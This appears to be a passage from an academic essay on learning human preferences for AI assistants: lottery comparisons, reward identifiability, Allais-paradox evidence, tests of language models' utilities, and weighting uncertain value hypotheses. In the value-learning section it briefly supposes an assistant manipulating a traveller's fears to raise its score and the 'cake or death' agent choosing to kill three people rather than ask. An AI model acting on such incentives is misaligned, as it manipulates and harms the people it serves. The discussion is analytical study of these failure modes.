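The method goes wrong when some pairs are easier to judge than others. Suppose the timetable now prints journey times in large type, and the traveller picks the fast train over the slow one 96 per cent of the time. Both logarithms are now 3.2, so the model puts the slow train halfway up the scale. But her preferences haven't changed, and she would still want a 0.8 chance of the fast train to give up the slow one. In a starker example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious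 spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are almost the same, so the model scores the two improvements as about equally large.

They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so developers don't observe the frequencies, and the model has to estimate them from similar pairs. If different people supply the answers, the frequencies also reflect how much those people disagree.

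Whitfill and Slocum also test the model against their data and find that the stated amounts are more tightly concentrated than the formula's logistic curve predicts. This is weak evidence against the formula, which describes how answers to one question vary and doesn't restrict how strengths vary from pair to pair. On new pairs, rewards trained on the amounts predicted other amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than rewards trained by DPO. Part of that gap could come from a difference in units, since money sets the scale of the rewards trained on amounts and noise sets the scale of the DPO rewards.

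Comparing lotteries removes the need for such a unit. The result by Chambers and colleagues on mistaken answers uses only which lottery the person chose in each pair, and it holds even if the person is much more reliable on some pairs than on others. Mistakes slow the designer down, but she doesn't need them to learn strength of preference, as she does when people compare sure outcomes.

### Answers that go round in circles

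Fitting utilities to comparisons always gives a result, even if the answers contain cycles. Suppose a person compares six routes, numbered from worst to best, and all her answers follow that order except one. She prefers route 5 to route 4 and route 4 to route 3, but she also prefers route 3 to route 5. A simple way to fit utilities is to count +1 for each preference and choose the numbers whose differences come closest to these values in total squared error. Each route's utility is then its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of routes:

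| Route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cycle | −5/6 | −3/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| With the cycle | −5/6 | −3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The three routes in the cycle end up exactly equal, and the others don't move. This seems reasonable, since people are more likely to contradict themselves about options that are close in value. Such contradictions might show which outcomes lie near each other, but they can't replace the standard gamble. The first row of utilities is evenly spaced only because each win counts the same. If the traveller consistently prefers the fast train to the slow one and the slow one to no trip, the method puts the slow train in the middle, whatever her threshold.

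When answers have strengths, we can see exactly what the fit leaves out. Suppose a person prefers the coast route to the valley route with strength 4, the valley route to the mountain route with strength 4, and the mountain route to the coast route with strength 1. The best-fitting utilities are 1 for the coast, 0 for the valley and −1 for the mountain. These imply a strength of 1 for coast over valley, 1 for valley over mountain and 2 for coast over mountain. Subtracting these differences from the person's answers leaves a preference of strength 3 for coast over valley, valley over mountain and mountain over coast. This split, called the Hodge decomposition, divides any set of pairwise strengths into a part that comes from utilities and a part that doesn't. On three options, the second part is a pure cycle. The split is unique, and a computer can find it by solving linear equations.

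One could instead reverse as few answers as possible until no cycle is left. This keeps most of what the person said, but when three equally strong preferences form a cycle, the choice of which one to reverse is arbitrary. Finding the fewest reversals is also, in general, computationally very hard for large sets of answers. The Hodge decomposition treats a cycle of three equally strong preferences as three ties. Neither method shows that the person was mistaken. If she really prefers the mountain to the coast, both methods replace her preference with one that is easier to represent. A designer who sees a large cyclic part has reason to ask the person about those answers again.

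For lotteries, each score must also be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes. The part of the comparisons that the fit does not explain then includes violations of independence as well as cycles.

### What different data reveal about reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is further removed from the data than the utility of an outcome is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether a kind of data is good enough. Rewards belong to the same group if they would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts. The data are sufficient for a purpose if all rewards within each group serve that purpose equally well. By this test, comparisons of lotteries are sufficient for picking the best policy, but not for the training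 in the last section that penalises distance from a reference model, because multiplying all rewards by ten changes the result of that training without changing the comparisons.

The test also shows when better algorithms can't help. If a summary of the reward is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is anything calculated from that summary. For example, the order of the sure outcomes is too ambiguous for choosing between p and q, so no analysis of that order will settle the choice.

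Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless in every environment. Suppose a designer adds 5 to the assistant's reward when the traveller reaches a station and subtracts 5 when she leaves it. Ignoring discounting, a journey that passes through the station has the same total reward as before. Potential shaping generalizes this by giving each state s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, everything added cancels except the number for the starting state. If all trajectories start with the same number, their totals all change by the same amount, so comparing trajectories, or lotteries over them, cannot reveal the change. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

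Other ambiguity becomes harmful when circumstances change. Suppose the fast line runs with probability 0.9. One reward function gives 1 if the train runs and 0 if the railway cancels it, while another gives 0.9 in both cases. Every policy has the same expected reward under both, so we can't tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational traveller buy tickets. If the probability that the line runs drops to 0.7, the ticket's expected reward falls to 0.7 under the first function but stays at 0.9 under the second. An assistant that had learned the second would keep buying it instead of a ticket for the slow train. A single comparison between a train that runs and one that doesn't would have revealed the difference.

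Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories give even more information. If they satisfy the four axioms, they determine the total reward of each trajectory except for the choice of zero and unit. Comparisons of sure trajectories can give some of the same information if rewards add up over time. For example, a traveller with utilities (1, 0.8, 0) for each day is indifferent between five days of slow trains and four days of fast trains followed by a day at home. Her indifference fixes her threshold at 0.8 without a gamble, but only if a missed day is equally bad for her whatever happens during the rest of the week, and she may well disagree.

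Later work studies learners that have the wrong model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both this problem and ambiguity. It draws on papers that the computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate published in 2023 and 2024, including one on how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in that model.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

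A wrong model of how people choose can make the values inferred from their choices arbitrarily wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function.

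Suppose the traveller always buys the slow ticket. She may want it and be good at getting what she wants, want to avoid it and be systematically bad at doing so, or want nothing and buy it out of habit. Watching her in other stations doesn't help, since all three explanations can fit whatever she does there. This ambiguity can affect what the assistant should do, whereas the arbitrary scale of a utility function never does. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could incur.

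Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each moment. A realistic account, with particular desires and human biases, takes longer to describe. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues her goals from someone who reliably frustrates the opposite goals.

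Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and claim the result only for reasonable languages, but nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. The easier theorem, that any reward fits any behaviour, doesn't depend on the language.

They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that observation can't supply, which they call normative assumptions. Some researchers had already assumed specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach they mention learns how people plan from examples, assuming that their planning is close to rational, with some noise.

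Asking questions doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. When the traveller says that she would rather have the slow train than a 0.75 chance of the fast one, the designer assumes that she is trying to report her preference and usually succeeds. Chambers and colleagues make the same assumption when they require the better option to be the more likely choice. If she were more likely to choose the worse option on every question, their method would converge on the reverse of her ranking, and none of her answers would reveal the error. People make this assumption about each other all the time, and it is much weaker than assuming that a person plans well, since the traveller could plan her journeys badly and still know which train she wants.

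## Whether people and language models compare lotteries consistently

The methods in the last section look for a ranking that fits a person's answers and obeys the axioms. Experiments since the 1950s have found that many people's answers fit no such ranking. Language models increasingly give such answers on people's behalf, so the question now arises whether the models' answers fit one.

### The Allais choices

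In Allais's original version of the two choices described earlier, the prizes are 100 million and 500 million francs instead of €1 million and €5 million. We can write each option as its probabilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million:

| Choice | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1, 0) | (0.01, 0.89, 0.10) |
| Second | (0.89, 0.11, 0) | (0.90, 0, 0.10) |

In both rows, the arrow from the safe option to the risky one is

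(0.01, −0.11, 0.10).

In both choices, moving from the safe option to the risky one takes 0.11 of probability from the middle prize, gives 0.10 to the best prize, and adds 0.01 to the chance of winning nothing. Under independence, whether a move is an improvement depends only on its arrow, not on where in the triangle it starts. But a person who strictly prefers the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second treats the same arrow as a change for the worse in one corner and an improvement in another. No half-plane fits both answers, because it would have to both contain the arrow and exclude it. Giving up continuity doesn't help, because lexicographic rankings satisfy independence too. Someone who picks this way can satisfy independence only if she is indifferent in both choices and happened to pick differently.

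Choosing the risky option first and the safe option second violates independence for the same reason. Allais's challenge was persuasive because people seemed to make the opposite mistake, if it is a mistake, far more often.

### How often people violate independence

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". A working-paper version, with 83 experiments and 9,152 pairs of answers, lists the results one by one. The share of people whose two answers satisfy independence ranges from 26 to 95 per cent. Some of the variation appears in experiments by the economist John Conlisk, by Huck and Müller, and by Baillon and colleagues:

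| Experiment | People | Consistent | Safe, then risky | Risky, then safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, same choices in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, real prizes up to $28 | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, real prizes up to $23 | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

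About half of Conlisk's subjects (the first row) were consistent, as they would be if they had tossed a coin for every answer. But they gave Allais's pattern more than six times as often as its opposite. Coin-tossers would give the two inconsistent patterns equally often, and so would people who followed a consistent ranking and made mistakes equally often in both choices.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. In Allais's choices, the risky option moves ten times as much probability from the middle prize to the best prize as to nothing. Baillon and colleagues divided that probability almost evenly, and most of their subjects took the risky option in the first choice and the safe one in the second. Blavatskyy and colleagues find this reversal in other experiments with an even division. They also find that Allais's pattern is more common when the middle prize is close to the best one and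 when the prizes are large. It also seems to be about 10 percentage points more common when the prizes are imaginary, but the standard error is 6 points once they allow for similarities between experiments by the same team.

The most awkward result for a designer is that presentation affects people's choices. Showing the options as plain lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, makes Allais's pattern about 13.5 percentage points more common. Expected utility theory treats a gamble in stages and its one-stage equivalent as the same lottery. If people answer differently for the two, their answers don't define a ranking of lotteries until somebody chooses a format.

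The earlier example of a traveller who changes her mind once a strike may halve all her chances illustrates the common-ratio effect, a related family of violations. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) reviewed 14,909 observations from 39 articles in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* and found that this effect also depends systematically on the design of the experiment.

So a designer who asks about small sums, in stages, can expect mostly consistent answers. It is less clear how consistent answers about large stakes would be, where a wrong ranking does the most harm, because nearly all the experiments with large prizes used hypothetical ones.

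### Nearly ten thousand choices

Allais built his choices to expose a violation, so they don't show how badly expected utility predicts choices between gambles in general. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) addressed this with 9,831 choice problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each problem offered two gambles, and the experimenters paid participants according to one choice picked at random.

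They then trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the problems to predict how many people would choose each gamble, and tested them on the rest. Each network had to respect the structure of a theory. The one for expected utility could learn any utility function for money, but had to weight the utilities by the stated probabilities. The last column gives the share of problems in which the network predicted the more popular gamble:

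| Theory | What the network may learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also any distortion of the probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two utility functions and two distortions | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent | Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |

The context-dependent network is allowed to violate independence and transitivity, so its accuracy estimates how well any theory could do. It still gets 15.2 per cent of problems wrong, compared with 18.6 per cent for expected utility. On this measure, the restrictions of expected utility account for only 3.4 percentage points of its error rate.

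That is encouraging for a designer who only wants to predict typical choices, but the average doesn't show where the errors fall. Peterson and colleagues compared the best network with the simpler theories and found the largest differences in two kinds of problem. In the first, every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, yet some people choose the worse gamble, which nobody would want an assistant to copy. In the second, people choose between a likely loss and a very uncertain prospect, and it is much harder to tell whether they are making a mistake or expressing an attitude to risk.

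The results also suggest that the value of a gamble depends on what it is compared with, since allowing for this produced the largest single gain in performance. If this is true of individuals, a person may have no single ranking for the designer to recover. But the main results pool many people, and a group can violate the axioms even if every member obeys them, just as majority voting can produce cycles. Peterson and colleagues therefore also fitted models to individual participants. The mixture of theories again predicted better than prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

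### Two methods, two utilities

The standard gamble, which decision analysts call probability equivalence, keeps the slow train fixed and varies the chance of the fast one. Another procedure, certainty equivalence, keeps the gamble fixed, say at a 0.8 chance of the fast train, and asks how slow a guaranteed train could be before the traveller preferred to gamble. The two procedures give the same utilities for someone who satisfies the axioms, but in experiments they give systematically different ones.

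Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, trace this to decision analysts using expected utility both to calculate what a person should choose and to infer her utilities from what she does choose. They keep expected utility for the first purpose but use prospect theory for the second. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses extra weight and distort probabilities.

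A simplified example shows how much such a correction can matter. When the designer offers the traveller a slow train for certain, she may start to think of it as hers. The fast train is then a gain and no trip is a loss. Suppose losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, an estimate that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. If u is the slow train's utility, with the fast train at 1 and no trip at 0, her indifference at a chance of 0.8 means that

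0.8 (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.2 × u,

so u = 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. If we also undo the distortions of probability that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, u falls to about 0.51.

The correction is large enough to change decisions. In the earlier comparison of p = 0.5 A + 0.2 B + 0.3 C with q = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + 0.2 C, q is better only when u is above 2/3. With u = 0.64, p is slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.628 compared with 0.620 for q.

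In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, their corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. They recommend the corrections when the analyst can't resolve the biases by talking with the person. But *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk* (Bleichrodt, 2001) found that one-stage gambles gave systematically different utilities from equivalent two-stage gambles, and that correcting for the usual distortion of probabilities made the gap larger. Bleichrodt suggests loss aversion, or people adjusting too little from an initial figure, as possible causes.

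Even when prospect theory describes choices under risk better than expected utility, the utilities it yields may not be useful for other kinds of decisions. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory*, used simple measurements to predict more complex choices. Prospect theory predicted risky decisions better than expected utility did, but not decisions about outcomes at different times. They advise against using the standard gamble to value states of health, where it has been most influential.

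A more basic difficulty may be that a prize can lose value by being uncertain. *Probabilistic Outcomes Are Valued Less in Expectation, Even Conditional on Their Realization* (Paolacci and André, 2024) reports eight experiments in which people expected to enjoy an uncertain outcome less than a certain one, even supposing that the uncertain outcome occurred. Imagine that the traveller values a fast train at 1 if she gets it for certain but at 0.9 if she wins it in a gamble. If the slow train is worth 0.8 to her, she will choose the gamble only when her chance of winning is above 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the designer will record the slow train's utility as 0.89 rather than 0.8.

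We could treat a fast train won in a gamble as a different outcome from a fast train she is certain to get. Her answers then obey the axioms again, but we can no longer use the standard gamble to measure the slow train against a certain fast one, because a certain fast train can never be a prize in a gamble.

### Putting lotteries to language models

A value learner may rely on a language model instead of questioning the traveller directly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a growing number of systems in which users state their preferences in ordinary language and a language model turns these statements into utilities, comparisons or constraints. The model's comparisons then need to be consistent too. They are also worth studying because the model may come to act on preferences of its own.

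In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes described in text, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each question gave two options, A and B, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, and fitted a noise model in which every outcome has an average utility and a variance. On pairs left out of the fit, the utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes.

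These results concern outcomes, and an ordering of outcomes doesn't determine an ordering of lotteries. So Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, for example a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They used the model's choices between a lottery and other options to fit a utility to the lottery as a whole, then compared this with the average of the utilities fitted to its outcomes. They report that the average gap between the two was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a correlation of −87.4 per cent across models. Their chart shows average gaps of very roughly 0.3 to 1.0, on a scale where the fitted utilities lie between about −3 and 3.

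A model could pass this test by doing arithmetic with the stated percentages, so Mazeika and colleagues also used implicit lotteries, which give no probabilities. For instance, the value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be about the average value of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win. This is Jeffrey and Bolker's rule for the desirability of an event. The gap shrank here as well, though the correlation was weaker, at −67.6 per cent.

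The trend is evidence that more capable models come closer to treating lotteries as expected utility requires, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If a small model answers almost at random, the utilities estimated from its answers are meaningless for both lotteries and outcomes, so they will match badly whatever its attitude to risk. Part of the improvement may therefore come from answering less randomly. A small average gap is also compatible with Allais's pattern, where a difference of a hundredth in one probability decides the choice, so the average does not show whether a model satisfies independence.

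More direct tests give less favourable results. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's preferences across the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes. Neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory reproduced even the general shape of the map. *Utility Engineering* also includes Gemma-2-9B, though not as one of its largest models.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests reasoning models separately on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, which can reveal violations that a single fitted score would obscure. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that a test of the same four axioms that year found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models generated more reasoning before answering. Researchers have also built sequences of trades that extract money from language models, so exploitability is a practical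 concern for models that trade.

### Order and wording

The best-known criticism of *Utility Engineering* is that the order of the options can affect a model's choice. For some pairs, a model picks the first option whichever outcome it is. Mazeika and colleagues found such order effects even in frontier models of the time. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly tended to pick "B".

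They interpret the habit as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie, just as a person with no preference might always take the option on the left. Averaging over both orders turns the habit into an even split, and they show that utilities fitted to the averages predict new choices much better.

The better fit doesn't establish their interpretation, because averaging also helps if the model has a preference that is hidden by a stronger effect of position. Suppose that, without any effect of position, it would choose x over y 73 per cent of the time, which is log odds of 1. If coming first adds 5 to an option's log odds, the model picks x 99.8 per cent of the time when x comes first and 1.8 per cent when it comes second. The average is 50.8 per cent, which can't be distinguished from indifference with 20 samples. A better test would be to improve x a little. If the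 model had been indifferent, it should now choose x in both orders.

Newer models have the same problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models pairs of nearly identical options and scored how evenly they chose between them, with 1 as the ideal. The best of its base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 0.836, while Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. The models largely satisfied the paper's measures of completeness, transitivity and continuity. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative appeal of the first two. This is a different condition from the independence axiom, despite the similar name.

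Wording seems to matter less in Mazeika and colleagues' own checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, renamed the options and put the question inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions correlated highly. But the outcomes range from a coffee mug to a devastating asteroid impact. Over such a wide range, two sets of utilities can correlate highly and still rank many pairs of similar value differently.

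All these versions also asked nearly the same question. The original prompt says that the options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asks which state the model would prefer. One might take this as asking which piece of news is more welcome. Children are saved from terminal illnesses every day, so hearing of one more case changes little, whereas an unexpected gift of $30 is new information. A model that answered this way would seem to value $30 above a child's life.

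Replications with newer models confirm the basic finding about outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in each of the 28 combinations of model and topic. But there was a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour when the outcomes were used as incentives in other tasks. So although the utilities describe how a model answers this kind of question, they may not describe which outcomes it would work for.

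*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* applies a stricter test to the models, because it examines amounts as well as choices. It checks whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the average of a model's numerical judgements, and concludes that it can't. A designer can still fit utilities to such judgements, but the fitted values won't show that the judgements are inconsistent.

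### Which answer should the designer discard?

One reply to all this evidence is that the axioms are standards for how people ought to rank lotteries, not descriptions of how they do. On this view, Allais's subjects no more refute expected utility than mistakes in addition refute arithmetic. Whether the axioms deserve that status is the subject of the earlier dispute about independence. Even if they do, they show only that at least one of a subject's two answers is wrong, not which one, so the value learner still has to work with both.

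A designer who corrects the answers to Allais's two choices by changing as few as possible could change either one. Let t be the threshold probability of 100 million francs, with 500 million as the best outcome and nothing as the worst. In both choices, the safe option is better exactly when 0.11t is greater than 0.10, which means t is above 10/11, or about 0.909. If she changes the second answer, t is above 10/11, and an assistant should keep a certain 100 million when offered a 0.90 chance of 500 million for it. If she changes the first, t is below 10/11, and the assistant should give up the 100 million for a 0.92 chance of 500 million.

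More questions don't necessarily break the tie, because the count depends on which questions the designer asks. The designer could add four choices with the same arrow from the middle of the triangle, where nothing is certain. If the subject takes the risky option each time, the count is five to one against her first answer. But the designer could instead have asked the first question in five different wordings and found a count of five to one in favor of that answer. Repetition helps correct random mistakes, but here the subject may give the same pair of answers every time.

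There is a stronger case for asking the person to think again, since she may know which answer she regrets. In experiments by Cherry and Shogren that Blavatskyy and colleagues include, people made Allais's choices before and after encountering arbitrage, meaning trades that profit from inconsistency. Consistency rose from 26 to 48 per cent among the 54 people who faced real arbitrage, and from 33 to 54 per cent among the 61 who were only told about it, so about half were still inconsistent. Arbitrage also pushed people only to be consistent, which a person can achieve by changing either answer. Which one she changes may depend on how the experimenter explains the problem.

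A designer can also correct answers with a theory of bias, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do. They find that two methods agree on utilities after correction but not before, which supports the theory. But if two methods agree on a set of utilities, they also agree on the squares of those utilities, so agreement alone can't show that the corrected values are right. The traveller's indifference at 0.8 fits a utility of 0.8 without loss aversion and a utility of 0.64 with it equally well. And if she really cares about losing a seat she thought was hers, the correction removes something she values. This is a mild case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that we can't separate a person's goals from her errors using behaviour alone.

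Averaging away a language model's attraction to the letter A is uncontroversial because we already know, independently of the model's answers, that the letter has nothing to do with how good an outcome is. People disagree about whether certainty is similarly irrelevant in Allais's problem, since some think it is worth giving up some expected money for. Having a language model reason at length doesn't settle that disagreement. The model might become consistent by ranking every gamble by its expected amount of money, which would misrepresent a cautious user. *Revealed Rationality* makes the general point that a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing the wrong objectives.

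The designer may decide to keep both answers, using one ranking with t above 10/11 and another with t below it, and let the assistant act whenever the same option ranks higher in both. If the two rankings put t at 0.95 and 0.85, and someone offers a 0.5 chance of 500 million in exchange for the certain 100 million, the certain 100 million ranks higher in both and the assistant turns down the trade. If the offer is a 0.9 chance instead, the certain 100 million ranks higher with t at 0.95 but lower with t at 0.85.

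## Combining several rankings when values are uncertain or differ

Suppose a booking assistant can send a traveller by plane, train or coach, but isn't sure what she wants. It has two hypotheses about her values. Under the first, she wants to arrive quickly, so the plane is best and the train is almost as good. Under the second, she is afraid of flying, so the train is best and even the coach is better than the plane.

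| Value hypothesis | Probability | Plane (x) | Train (y) | Coach (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants speed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| She fears flying | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The utilities in each row represent one ranking of lotteries, and their scale is arbitrary. The choice of scale doesn't matter when the assistant acts on a single row, but it does when the assistant has to weigh one row against the other.

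### Averaging candidate utility functions

Dewey's value learner weights each candidate utility function by its probability, which depends on what the agent has done and observed so far, as the wiki entry on *value learning* explains. For the traveller, the weighted averages are:

plane: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
train: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94
coach: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The assistant books the train. Multiplying the second row by 0.1 gives (0, 0.1, 0.05), which represents the same ranking of lotteries. The train's average falls to 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, the plane's stays at 0.60, and the assistant books the plane instead. The choice switches when the multiplier drops below 0.15. So the assistant can know both rankings completely, along with their probabilities, and still have no basis for choosing between the two tickets.

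The zero of each scale usually doesn't matter. Adding 5 to every utility in the second row adds 2 to all three averages. But this assumes the assistant's actions don't affect how probable the second hypothesis is on average. If the assistant could make the traveller afraid of flying, say by showing her films of crashes, the row with the extra 5 would get more weight and the assistant's expected score would rise. Ordinary learning doesn't create this incentive, because a consistent learner expects evidence to leave the probability unchanged on average.

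Dewey's agent also has to use the right probabilities when it thinks about the future. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that it must judge each action by the utility function it will have after the action. The "cake or death" example, recounted in the online post *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, shows why. An agent considers two possibilities equally likely. Either only cakes have value, at 1 each, or only deaths do, at 1 each. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which has value.

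Under the agent's present probabilities, the cake is worth 0.5 and the three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each result half the time, for an average of 1, so the agent would rather kill three people without asking. If it instead judges each future by the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if nobody is there to answer, it still causes the deaths. It does so only because somebody chose to give a cake and a death the same value on their respective scales.

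### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Harsanyi's theorem, which we met as an argument for utilitarianism, is also a strong argument for averaging, because it works as well for value hypotheses as for the members of a society. Suppose that the separate rankings and the combined one all satisfy the four axioms, and that the combined one meets the Pareto condition (here, that p is at least as good as q if it is so on every separate ranking). Then the combined ranking has a utility function of the form

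w = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c,

where u₁, …, uₙ represent the separate rankings and none of the weights a₁, …, aₙ is negative.

With three outcomes and two hypotheses, we can see this in the triangle of lotteries. Each hypothesis has a half-plane of improving arrows. The arrows that are improving under both hypotheses form the wedge where the half-planes overlap, and by the Pareto condition the combined half-plane must contain this wedge. The combined half-plane's perpendicular vector must then point between those of the two hypotheses, so it is a sum of non-negative multiples of them.

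The theorem allows every direction in between. For the traveller, it rules out the coach, because the train is better on both hypotheses. The plane is 0.1 better than the train on the first hypothesis and 1 worse on the second, so the plane is the better choice if the first weight is more than ten times the second. The ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 with the original utilities, which favours the train, and 0.6/0.04 = 15 after rescaling, which favours the plane, and both ratios are consistent with Harsanyi's assumptions.

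*The Sign Estimator* (2025) states a version of the theorem in which society must also treat people symmetrically, and concludes that it should maximise the plain sum of their utilities. But symmetry alone can't supply the missing unit. If one traveller has the first row's utilities and another has the second's, adding the rows gives each of them a weight of 1. So does adding the first row to a tenth of the second, if we rescale the second traveller's utilities to a tenth of their size. To say that two people count equally, we first have to say how large a gain to one equals a given gain to the other.

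### Normalising the scales

One remedy is to set each row's scale by a fixed rule. The simplest is range normalisation, which sets the worst outcome in every row to 0 and the best to 1. The traveller's two rows already have this form, so the train scores higher, 0.94 to 0.60. Multiplying a row by 0.1 doesn't change this result, because normalisation reverses the multiplication.

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to give every utility function the same variance, which measures how far its values spread around their average. They want equally probable theories to have equal influence. In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.45 for the first row and 0.41 for the second. Multiplying the second row by 1.1 makes the two standard deviations equal, and the train ranks first again.

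Both rules make the scale depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the assistant discovers a small propeller plane, which would terrify the traveller if she fears flying. Its utility is −9 on the second row's scale and 0.5 on the first row's. The second row now runs from −9 to 1, so range normalisation divides its differences by ten. The train's advantage over the ordinary plane if she is afraid shrinks to 0.1. Weighted by probability, this is 0.04, while the plane's advantage if she isn't afraid is 0.06, so the assistant books the ordinary plane. Equalising the variances has the same effect. It is odd that discovering how much the propeller plane might frighten her, when nobody would book it, gives her fear of ordinary planes less weight.

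Variance also depends on how we count outcomes. If ten coaches leave during the day and we list each one separately, the second row's multiplier rises from 1.1 to about 1.7. A designer could fix the list once, for all the decisions the assistant will ever make, and give each outcome a weight. That would make the assistant's choices consistent, but assistants whose designers used different lists could still choose different tickets for the same traveller.

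Some value hypotheses are difficult to put on a common scale. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers an exchange rate between a population's total well-being and its average. A rate that looks sensible for the present population may fail if technology allows a much larger one, because the total keeps growing while the average doesn't, so the average eventually has almost no influence on the result.

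### Ranking pairs of hypothesis and outcome

Another remedy is to pair each option with the values of the person it is for, as in "the plane, for someone who fears flying", so that one ranking includes the trade-offs. Booking the plane is then a lottery with probability 0.6 of the plane for someone who wants speed and 0.4 of the plane for someone who fears flying. If a designer can rank all lotteries over the six pairs, and her ranking satisfies the axioms, a single utility function covers both rows, and the choice of scale applies to both.

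Besides the two rankings she already has, she only needs to say how likely the traveller must be to fear flying for the train to be as good as the plane. She can find this threshold probability by comparing lotteries. If her answer is 1/11, the traveller is ten times as likely not to fear flying at the threshold, so a loss of 0.1 from the slower train for a traveller without the fear balances a loss of 1 from the plane for a traveller with it, and the table is right as it stands. If her answer is 1/2, she has to multiply the second row by 0.1. The assistant gives the fear a probability of 0.4, so it books the train in the first case and the plane in the second.

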